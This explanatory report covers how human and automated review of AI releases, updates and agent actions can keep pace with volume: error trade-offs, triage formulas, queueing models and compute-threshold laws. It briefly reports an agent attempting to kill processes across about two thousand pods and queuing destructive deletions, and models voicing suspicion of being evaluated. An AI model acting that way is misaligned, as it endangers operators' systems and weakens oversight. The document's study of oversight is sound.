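# Reviewing AI updates and agent actions when there are too many to check one by one

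## What has to be reviewed, and why reviewers fall behind

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release new models every few weeks and keep changing the ones already in use. They also sell AI agents, which are systems that use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages with little human direction. A new model, a change to an existing one or a single agent action can do harm, so people try to check them. The obvious method is case-by-case review, in which a person judges each one on its own facts against stated criteria. This works when there are few cases, but there are now more than people can review, and agents' actions exceed that limit by a factor of thousands. Developers, users and regulators therefore have to decide which cases a person should review and how to handle the rest.

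### Releases, updates and agent actions

A *case* here means any one thing that somebody could review. The largest kind of case is the release of a new model. On 18 November 2026, for example, Google released Gemini 4 Neon to software developers and paying subscribers. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes it as a general-purpose model for long programming and office tasks that can also direct a team of agents running on a smaller model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Reviewers of a release have to consider what the model might do for any user, before anyone knows what users will want.

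An update is a change to a system that people already use, such as further training, new standing instructions, new tools or different safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed a default setting in its programming agent, Claude Code. Until then, the agent had by default asked the user to approve its actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that new sessions on several subscription plans now start in "auto mode", where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) checks the actions instead. The change required no new model, but it moved many safety decisions from people to software.

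An agent action is one step that an agent takes in the world. The same announcement gives an example from inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a shared cluster of computers). It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors that were training other models. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

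These kinds overlap a little. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor's. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. Testing only the underlying model can't verify that claim, so a release like this needs separate reviews of the model and its safeguards.

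### Who does the reviewing

Developers' own safety teams review releases first, sometimes with outside evaluators. Before the November release, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation METR and a group named Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Fable and Mythos. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model was not supposed to escape. But according to Help Net Security, the two models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

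Developers have more say over who reviews an update than over who reviews an agent's actions. Anthropic spent several months testing auto mode, worked with the safety company Apollo Research on simulated attacks, and commissioned a further evaluation from another firm, Trajectory Labs. It gave administrators at large customers extra time to examine the change before auto mode became their default. It gave individual subscribers a week's notice and the option of switching back.

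The person using an agent is usually also the one who reviews its actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who are told to double-check everything but have hardly any means of doing so. While trying to finish their work, users are also supposed to judge whether each command the agent proposes is safe. Regulators mostly don't review individual actions and instead place duties on others. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight, including the ability to notice anomalies, intervene and override the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind list what an overseer must be able to do, with little attention to whether a person can do it at every decision.

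People remain legally responsible for their agents' actions even when there are too many to review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the management term "span of control" for the amount of activity one person can really supervise, and argues that agents already exceed the span of the person legally responsible for them. The problem arises even with one person and one agent, and it becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many agents.

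### How far behind they are

Gemini 4 Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Google had earlier taken more than twice as long to release four of its cheaper, faster Flash models, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). If a full assessment of a model's risks takes an outside team three weeks, the team could have finished only two in the time Google released four Gemini 4 models. An assessment can also be out of date by the time it is finished. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* notes that Neon replaced Argon, which Google had introduced on 1 October, so a two-month assessment of Argon would have described a model that Google had already replaced.

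An update can make a review out of date before the review is published. Trajectory Labs compared auto mode with a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, using the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the comparison on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its feature, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that this could change the results.

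The gap is much larger for agent actions. If a person takes two minutes to read a proposed command, work out what it would do and decide whether to allow it, they can review 240 actions in an eight-hour day with no breaks. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, in which a system of agents wrote most of a web browser. The system ran for a week without human intervention and made 10 million tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool), or about 1.4 million a day. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would have taken nearly 6,000 people working every day of that week.

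Reviewers can skip the many tool calls that merely open a file, but the changes that remain can still be too many to check. Lin's system peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved batches of code changes) an hour. Giving each commit the same two minutes, which is hasty for code, would keep 33 people busy at once. Automated checks can fall behind too. Lin's team first made all work pass through an "integrator", a central quality check within the agent system, but removed it after it became a bottleneck for hundreds of worker agents. They chose to accept a small, steady rate of errors. That was reasonable for a research browser that no outsider would use, but it would be a much worse choice for a hospital's records.

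TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* reports a demonstration by one Anthropic engineer in which more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days on a prototype operating system. Few users run agents on this scale, but ordinary use is moving in the same direction. Even with far fewer agents, approving every command becomes the slowest part of the job once sessions last for hours or run side by side (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

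Mitchell and colleagues do not think thorough testing at release can make up for this. Agents are appealing because they work out how to do tasks nobody spelled out, so testers cannot list every sequence of actions beforehand, and testing long sequences is expensive. Some of the judging therefore has to happen while the agent is running. Human oversight scales worst for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify, according to work by Zhu and colleagues cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

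A shortage of review may not be visible from outside. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can check, and warns that it may set in long before any particular failure gets through. People may keep approving requests while paying less and less attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Some public code may also be getting little review. Amplifying, a website that tracks AI programming tools, found a review record on GitHub, the code-sharing service, for only 7% of the accepted code submissions that it attributed to Cursor's agent. That figure could understate human review, because developers can read code closely without leaving a record, or overstate it, because some of the recorded reviews may come from bots.

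### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Any reviewer, human or machine, can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful case that the reviewer lets through. A *false alarm* is a harmless case that the reviewer stops or sends on for closer inspection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses the same terms for agent actions and treats a miss as far worse than a false alarm. How often each happens depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful. The numbers below, including the base rate of 1%, are invented.

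| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 8 | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless cases | 50 (false alarms) | 940 | 990 |
| All cases | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

This reviewer catches eight in ten harmful cases and wrongly stops about one in twenty harmless ones. Because harmful cases are rare, only eight of the 58 stopped cases are harmful, or about one in seven. If the base rate fell to one in a thousand and the reviewer's skill stayed the same, only about one in sixty stopped cases would be harmful. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a reviewer who approved all 1,000 original cases without reading them would be right 99% of the time and miss all ten harmful ones.

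*Review capacity* is the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. At 240 a day, one person would need more than four days to read all 1,000 cases. If an automated check passed on only the 58, the same person would finish in under two hours. But a check with these error rates would pass on 580,000 of Lin's 10 million tool calls, and reviewing those within the week would take about 345 people working every day.

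The table also assumes that everybody agrees on what counts as harmful. Turan had three AI-simulated reviewers, each with a different attitude to risk, label 125 agent actions. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. The gap may be different in everyday work, because Turan chose actions that were hard to judge and used simulated reviewers instead of people. Still, the base rate depends partly on what reviewers decide to count as harmful, as well as on what the agent does.

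### What can replace looking at everything

Several methods reduce the number of cases that need individual judgement. A threshold is a fixed value of a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model, with rules set in advance for cases above and below it. A trigger is an event or measurement that starts a review that would not otherwise happen. With approval in advance, a reviewer examines a plan or process once, and the developer may then make changes within its limits without asking again. Automated tests run each new version on the same tasks and flag versions that do worse. An automated reviewer is an AI model that approves or blocks another AI system's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. An audit sample is a selection of cases, random or weighted towards risk, that people examine to learn about the cases nobody examined.

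Which of these fits depends on how many cases there are, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how long a reviewer has.

Model releases are few enough that a reviewer can at least know about every one, even at Google's pace, and a developer may spend weeks testing each. The practical problem is choosing which models to assess fully, and thresholds suit that choice. A company can later withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

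Updates are more frequent, and many of them matter little. A developer can usually reverse one by restoring the old version or setting, though this does not repair anything that went wrong in the meantime. An update leaves the system mostly the same, so a reviewer can compare the old and new versions and concentrate on the differences. Automated tests and advance approval both rely on the two versions being similar, and triggers can flag updates that change the system too much for a light check.

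Agent actions are by far the most numerous items to review and leave the least time to do it. Lin's system averaged more than sixteen tool calls a second. Emergency shutdowns and rollbacks are the usual fallback when prevention fails, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that these may not help when an action is irreversible. Such actions appear to be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by the company's business customers' software, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, with less involvement on complex tasks than on simple ones. These figures are one model's judgements about one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could look only at single calls, so the figures would miss harm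 that builds up over a series of steps that each look harmless.

The 0.8% figure is only a rough guide, but if it held for a run the size of Lin's, 80,000 of the week's actions would be irreversible. About 48 people could read those at two minutes each, compared with 6,000 to read every action, though 48 is still a large staff for one project. Developers already filter out many actions before review. Cursor says that lists of pre-approved commands and sandboxing deal with many of its agents' actions, so its automated reviewer has to judge only a small share. The weak point is the sorting. Software would have to pick out the irreversible actions from thousands of harmless ones before they run, because a person couldn't keep up with sixteen actions a second.

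## When a fixed threshold does better than judging each case

Software can pick out irreversible actions before they run only if someone has already given it a fixed definition of "irreversible". The software then applies that definition to every case, including cases nobody had thought of. The alternative is to keep the criteria general and let a reviewer decide how they apply to each case. Lawmakers have faced the same choice for centuries, and much of the useful theory comes from the economics of law.

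### Paying once or paying every time

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analysed the choice between the two as a matter of cost. In Kaplow's terms, a rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers settle before anybody acts, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. A standard is one whose content a court or official settles afterwards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

A rule takes more work to create than a standard, because lawmakers have to find out beforehand which behaviour is acceptable and where the line should go. But they do that work once, whereas a standard has to be interpreted each time somebody applies it. Every driver has to guess what a court would call reasonable, and every court has to work it out again for the driver in front of it. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often a situation arises and the more alike its instances are. Kaplow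 adds that people who can easily find out what a rule requires are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose meaning they will learn only after they have acted.

A fixed rule saves time overall if it is used often enough to make up for the work of writing it. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours writing and testing a rule about which files an agent may delete. Software then applies the rule almost instantly, while a person would need two minutes to judge each deletion. After 1,200 deletions, the rule has saved as much time as it took to write and test. The Cursor experiment that built a web browser made about sixteen tool calls a second, so if they had all been deletions, it would have reached that number in 75 seconds. A rule for model releases would save weeks of assessment on each one, but there are few releases, and a rule that could replace a full assessment would be extremely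 hard to write.

That calculation leaves out mistakes. Suppose the reviewer's and the engineer's time costs $1 a minute, so the rule costs $2,400 to write and saves $2 on each deletion (all figures here are invented). If the rule lets through one more harmful deletion per thousand than a person would, and each one costs $500, the saving drops to $1.50 per deletion and the break-even point rises to 1,600 deletions. If each one costs $5,000, the rule loses $3 per deletion, and the total loss grows with the number of cases. A high number of cases is therefore a reason to use a rule only if the rule's extra mistakes cost less than the judging it saves.

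### Lines that cover too much or too little

A rule can produce mistakes even when everybody applies it perfectly, because the line may be in the wrong place. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a rule as over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should cover. A rule that sends every file deletion to a person for review is over-inclusive when an agent is deleting its own temporary files, and under-inclusive when an agent overwrites an important file with a blank one, which does the same damage without deleting anything. Telling reviewers to be more careful won't prevent either the false alarms or the misses.

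*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when somebody supplies the detail, so a rule need not be cruder than case-by-case judgement. A table of speed limits for each road, vehicle and type of weather would be a very detailed rule. A court that applied the reasonable-speed standard by asking only whether the driver had gone over 70 would be using a crude standard. Much over-inclusion therefore comes from keeping rules simple, and lawmakers could reduce it by writing longer ones, though longer rules take more work to write and apply.

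A classifier that a developer trains and then leaves unchanged is a rule in Kaplow's sense, since its content is settled before the agent acts, but it can make far more distinctions than anybody could write down or remember. An automated reviewer that reads general criteria and reasons about each action is closer to a standard. It replaces two minutes of a person's time per case with a small computing bill, which weakens the argument that frequent cases need rules. It still has to judge well enough, and a later section gives measured error rates. Situations that the developers didn't foresee remain a problem for both kinds of software.

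Human judgement is still better than a fixed threshold when cases are rare, varied or irreversible. If cases are rare, a rule saves little work, and there are few past examples to show where the threshold belongs. If they vary widely, any short rule will be wrong about many of them. If they are irreversible, developers can't learn from mistakes without lasting damage, because moving the threshold the next day doesn't restore a database that an agent has already wiped.

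Irreversibility can also be a reason for a strict rule. If an agent never has a good reason to delete the only copy of a company's backups, a flat ban blocks nothing useful, and a reviewer who granted an exception could only make things worse. Fixed thresholds also work well with judgement. For example, a rule that a person must approve any payment above $1,000 settles who decides and leaves the decision to that person.

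### Rules and principles for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues apply this reasoning to the regulation of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. They use the word "principle" for roughly what Kaplow calls a standard. For example, "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, following a particular protocol, is a rule. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two, and a single law can contain some that are much more specific than others.

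They propose four questions for setting an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be: how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether the companies' incentives match the purpose of the law. Further questions help decide whether legislators, regulators or the bodies that write voluntary standards should fill in the detail. For instance, a requirement that needs frequent revision should come from whoever can revise it most easily, which is seldom the legislature.

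In 2024, Schuett and colleagues advised starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Requirements should then probably become more rule-like as good practice emerges, although some could be rules from the start. They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices were new. They also assumed that developers were in the best position to invent better practices but had different incentives from the public. They thought regulators lacked expertise and information, but could judge whether a company's practices were adequate better than they could write detailed rules. Finally, they assumed that developers could cope with some legal uncertainty. They accepted that someone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more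 rules.

Principles take more work to enforce than rules because officials have to decide case by case whether a developer has met them. Starting with principles therefore gives regulators the most work when they have the fewest people able to do it, which is why Schuett and colleagues want the expertise built up urgently. If it doesn't arrive, developers will in effect interpret the principles for themselves, and their incentives, according to the same proposal, are out of line with the public interest. Enforcing a crude rule could then protect people better than a well-chosen principle that nobody has time to check, particularly when one company can release four models in seven weeks.

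Rules have also worked poorly in some industries. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. They moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had failed to prevent serious accidents, such as the one at Three Mile Island, and people still found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the comparison with AI is imperfect because the US military developed nuclear technology, so the regulators started out knowing more than the industry did. Companies can also game a specific rule. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road.

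The same four questions give a different answer for many agent actions. The risk of deleting a database that has no backup is well understood, and making a backup first would clearly reduce it. So a company can sensibly set strict rules on what its agents may delete, while a regulator holds the developer of the underlying model to a broad principle.

### When a review is worth its cost

A line that decides which cases go to a person should depend on what the person's attention would achieve. Suppose a case has probability *p* of being harmful, the harm would cost *H*, a reviewer would catch it with probability *c*, and the review costs *k*. If nobody looks, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If somebody looks, the harm still gets through with probability *p* × (1 − *c*), so the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *H*, plus *k* for the review. Looking is the cheaper option when

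*p* × *H* × *c* > *k*

A person should review a case when the probability of harm, times the size of the harm, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose an email to a customer has a 1% chance of doing $2,000 of damage, and a reviewer would notice the problem 80% of the time. Reviewing the email prevents $16 of expected harm. A two-minute review at $1 a minute costs $2, so the email is worth reading. If the email could do at most $100 of damage, the review would prevent only 80 cents of expected harm, so the email should go out unread.

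People who set review policies tend to consider probability and harm but forget *c*. A reviewer with two minutes has almost no chance of finding a subtle flaw in 5,000 lines of code, so a two-minute review is a waste of time, however dangerous the code might be. The developer needs a longer review or a different kind of check. If the reviewer sees an irreversible action only after it has run, *c* is zero because the review can no longer prevent the harm. If the damage is reversible, *H* shrinks to what it takes to undo the damage plus whatever went wrong in the meantime. *c* also falls when reviewers tire, as the section on human approval describes.

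*k* includes the reviewer's wages, the time the agent spends waiting, and the harmless actions the reviewer will stop by mistake. Nobody knows *p* precisely, but a rough guess is often good enough to apply the rule. In the first email example, reading the email is worthwhile unless the probability of harm is below one in 800, an eighth of the estimate.

Often the formula picks out more cases than people have time to review. Reviewing one case then means not reviewing another, so comparing each case's expected saving with the reviewer's wages no longer determines which ones to review. Instead, reviewers should rank the cases by expected saving, *p* × *H* × *c*, divided by review time, and work down from the top until the time runs out. Here are three kinds of action with invented figures.

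| Action | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Chance of catching it | Review time | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing a customer | 1% | $2,000 | 80% | 2 min | $16.00 | $8.00 |
| Merging a large code change | 4% | $5,000 | 50% | 20 min | $100.00 | $5.00 |
| Deleting a backed-up folder | 5% | $100 | 90% | 1 min | $4.50 | $4.50 |

At $1 a minute, all three are worth reviewing. The code change offers by far the largest saving, and the deletion is the most likely to go wrong, but the emails come first. Twenty minutes spent on ten emails prevent $160 of expected harm. The same twenty minutes would prevent $100 if they went on one code change, and $90 if they went on twenty deletions. Ranking by probability alone would have put the emails last, and ranking by size of harm alone would have put them second. (The ranking can go slightly wrong when the next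 case on the list doesn't fit into the time that is left, but with hundreds of short reviews this hardly matters.)

The point where reviewers run out of time shows whether they are reviewing too little or too much. If they get through all the emails and stop partway through the code changes, one more minute of reviewing would prevent $5 of harm and cost $1, which is a strong reason to hire another reviewer. If they reach cases where a minute prevents only 50 cents of harm, they are reviewing too much.

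### Two filters and 200 reviews

In practice, a filter usually selects which of the agent's actions people review, and the choice of filter can matter more than the number of reviewers. Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and that people can examine 200. Filter A misses 7% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of the harmless ones, while Filter B misses 17% and wrongly flags 0.4%. These rates are illustrative. Assume also that reviewers recognise every harmful action they examine, that all harms are equally bad, and that a flagged action goes ahead if nobody reviews it.

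Reviewers catch more harmful actions with B, although a developer who cared only about misses would choose A. A flags about 858 actions a day, of which 9.3 are harmful on average, but people can read only 200 of them, less than a quarter. If they pick those 200 at random, they catch about 2.2 harmful actions. B flags about 48 actions a day, of which 8.3 are harmful. People can read every flag and catch all 8.3, almost four times as many as with A, and still have time for another 152 reviews.

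If A produces a score as well as a yes or no, as many filters do, reviewers can catch more harmful actions by starting with the highest scores than by picking at random. If A's ranking were perfect, all 9.3 harmful actions it flagged would be in the top 200, and A would beat B. If the top 200 contained 80% of them, reviewers would catch 7.4, far more than the 2.2 they would catch by picking at random but still fewer than with B. A beats B only if the top 200 contains at least 89% of them.

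| What people examine | Reviews | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| A random 200 of all actions | 200 | 0.2 |
| A random 200 of A's flags | 200 | 2.2 |
| A's top 200, if 80% of its harmful flags are there | 200 | 7.4 |
| All of B's flags | 48 | 8.3 |
| A's top 200, with perfect ranking | 200 | 9.3 |

Reading only A's top 200 amounts to raising A's threshold until it flags 200 actions a day. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on how many harmful actions it places within the number that people can read, and its miss rate at one setting is a poor guide to that. When harms differ in size, the ranking should use the expected saving per minute from the previous section instead of the raw score. Otherwise, reviewers may spend the day on probable but trivial problems.

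With enough reviewers, A would catch more harmful actions than B, even without any ranking. At about 766 reviews a day, a random selection from A's flags catches as many as B does. If reviewers can read all 858 flags, A catches one more harmful action a day than B but requires 810 more reviews, or 27 hours of work at two minutes each. That would be worthwhile if the extra action might wipe a hospital's records, but not if the worst it might do is misspell a customer's name.

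The result also depends on what happens to the flags nobody reads. If the actions behind A's unread flags stayed blocked, A would stop 9.3 harmful actions a day, including those no reviewer reached. But about 650 harmless actions would also be left waiting for an approval that never came. Few developers would put up with that for long, and the users of those who did would probably switch the filter off.

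### When the queue does the damage

The example assumes that no cases carry over from one day to the next. In practice, cases wait in a queue and can do harm before anyone reviews them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) analyses this problem for social media, where reviewers are as heavily outnumbered as they are with agents. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every four million monthly posts.

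In the model, time passes in short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. The platform's software can identify a post's type, but only a human reviewer can find out how harmful that particular post is. The software decides whether to leave the post up or take it down for the time being, whether to queue it for human review, and which waiting post a reviewer sees next. People view a post for a limited number of periods, called its lifetime. A wrong decision does a little more damage in each period until a reviewer reverses it or the lifetime ends.

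Lykouris and Weng divide the resulting damage into three losses. Classification loss arises when the software misclassifies a whole type of post, for example because it has processed too few videos to detect that most of them are harmful. Idiosyncrasy loss arises when the software is right about the type but wrong about an individual post that nobody reviews. Delay loss is the damage that a wrong decision does while the post waits for a reviewer. Sending more posts to reviewers reduces idiosyncrasy loss but increases delay loss, so neither sending every post nor sending none works.

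The proof uses a small example in which one post arrives every period and a single reviewer completes a review in half of the periods. If the software never asks for help, the reviewer sits idle and every mistake lasts for the post's full lifetime. If it always asks, the queue grows by one post every two periods, until the reviewer is working through posts that people stopped viewing long ago. In both cases the avoidable damage grows in proportion to a post's lifetime. A fixed threshold does no better in the worst case, because every post might fall just short of it.

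The BACID algorithm uses a threshold that rises as more posts of the same type wait for review. For each type of post, it multiplies the expected damage per period if nobody reviews the post by the post's lifetime, then scales the result down by a constant. A new post joins the queue only if this scaled damage is at least as large as the number of posts of its type already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which people can review that type, and sends the reviewer the oldest post from the type with the highest product.

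As an invented example, suppose there is one type of post, with a lifetime of 10,000 periods and expected damage of 0.5 per period. Lykouris and Weng recommend a constant of 1/√(number of types × longest lifetime), which is 1/100 here. Multiplying the expected damage over the post's lifetime, 0.5 × 10,000, by this constant gives a scaled damage of 50, so a new post joins the queue if no more than 50 are waiting. If a reviewer finishes one post every two periods, a post at the back of a queue of 50 waits about 100 periods, or 1% of its lifetime. This is the same comparison as in the expected-cost rule, with the length of the queue in place of the cost of a review.

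Lykouris and Weng prove that under BACID the avoidable damage per period grows roughly with the square root of the time posts stay visible. If posts stay visible four times as long, the bound on avoidable damage doubles, whereas under the simple policies the damage could quadruple. They measure avoidable damage against an idealised planner with the same number of reviewers but no delay in reviewing the posts it chooses. The guarantee holds when traffic and staffing vary, but it weakens if the planner can shift reviewing time across long stretches. They also prove that no deterministic policy with fixed decision rules can beat square-root growth in every setting. Another version, for cases where the harm of each type of post isn't yet known, reserves one priority place in the queue for posts whose review would be most informative.

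The model also implies that reviewers should prioritize the types of post whose harmful cases do the most expected damage. Platforms often make the mistake of sending a post to a person when its average expected harm is close to zero, on the theory that borderline cases are the uncertain ones. Suppose one type of post has a harm of +0.1 or −0.1 at equal odds (negative harm means that the post does good). Its average is exactly borderline, but leaving it unreviewed does only 0.05 of expected damage per period. Another type has a harm of −1 nine times in ten and +5 the tenth time. Its average of −0.4 makes it look safe to leave up, but the occasional bad post brings the expected damage to 0.5 per period, so reviewers should spend their time on this type instead.

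Agent actions fit this model imperfectly. A harmful post does its damage gradually, so a short wait does little harm, but a command that wipes a disk does all its damage at once. The only safe provisional decision for such actions is to hold them, and the delay loss becomes the agent's lost working time. Lykouris and Weng also assume that human reviewers are always right, however long the queue is.

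*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a setting closer to current AI systems, in which a language model answers questions and can refer any of them to human experts, who are again assumed to be always right. The system has a measure of the language model's confidence, such as how many of several attempts agree. It should refer a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of a referral, including the extra wait for later questions.

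This makes the threshold depend on the backlog. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100, an expert's review as a loss of 5, and each round that a question waits as a loss of 1. The experts clear one question every two rounds on average. Consider the last question of the day, so that later arrivals don't affect the calculation. If the queue is empty, referring the question adds an expected loss of 6, so the system should refer it if the model's answer is less than 94% likely to be right. With ten questions waiting, the added loss is 26 and the threshold drops to 74%. With twenty waiting, it drops to 54%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right should therefore go to an expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when ten questions are waiting.

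Saketos and colleagues ran 50,000 medical exam questions through a small language model and referred some to experts. When the experts could answer each referral before the next question arrived, a method that took account of the queue did no better than one that ignored it. When the experts were slower and referrals piled up, taking account of the queue was essential to keeping costs low. A fixed threshold is therefore a reasonable choice for a team that can keep up with its referrals. Overloaded teams are the most likely to want a simple rule, but they lose the most by using a fixed threshold.

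Moving the threshold has limits. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) considers a system whose reliability drifts over time while its human experts become overloaded. One strategy it derives is to let the queue grow for a while when the AI gets worse, so that the backlog absorbs some of the risk. But if workload and drift are too high in combination, no policy can maintain the safety standard without an endlessly growing queue. Filter A is well past that kind of limit if company policy requires a person to read every flag. It adds 658 unread flags to the queue each day, or nearly 20,000 in a month. To stay within 200 reviews a day, a filter that catches as many harmful actions as A must raise false alarms on at most 1.9% of the harmless ones.

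## Thresholds that decide which AI models regulators examine

Regulators also have more AI models than they can examine, so they need a filter too. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have all chosen training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. This is far cruder than the classifiers that sort agent actions, because it compares a single number for each model with a fixed threshold.

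### What training compute measures

During training, a model processes a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This work is nearly all arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would need just over five weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. By their estimate, renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations or $70 million for 10²⁶, not counting staff or experiments.

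A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. Training a language model typically takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. Large runs are expensive, so companies plan them closely and already know this number. A cloud company can also check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Tests of what a model can do cannot replace this estimate before training, because they require a trained model.

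People disagree about which computation to count toward a threshold. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the European Union's AI Act includes the whole process, from the main training run to later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and they argue that developers repeat it so often that measuring every version would be burdensome. Their argument has weakened as developers have moved more of their training into the later stages, particularly for models that reason at length before answering.

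Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked only through three imperfect correlations. More compute usually reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk. But models have sometimes become worse at particular tasks as they grew, or improved in sudden jumps. The harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can withstand an attack.

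### The lines now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", a risk that could significantly affect the whole EU market. Under *Article 52*, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but left this procedure in place.

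The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A separate rule covers companies that modify somebody else's model. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and the company's duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The one-third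 rule doesn't apply to the original developer. However much further training the developer does, the result counts as the same model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

A third is a very high bar. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to perform 10²⁵ more, enough to train a new model that crosses the EU's threshold by itself. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after the main training run can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A company could therefore change a model a great deal while using far less than a third of its original training compute. The rule spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but it does little to identify which modifications are dangerous.

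The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher and add a test of company size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers then agreed to replace the cost test with California's revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

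| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU rule for modifiers | One third of the original model's training compute | Commission guidance, not binding on courts |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

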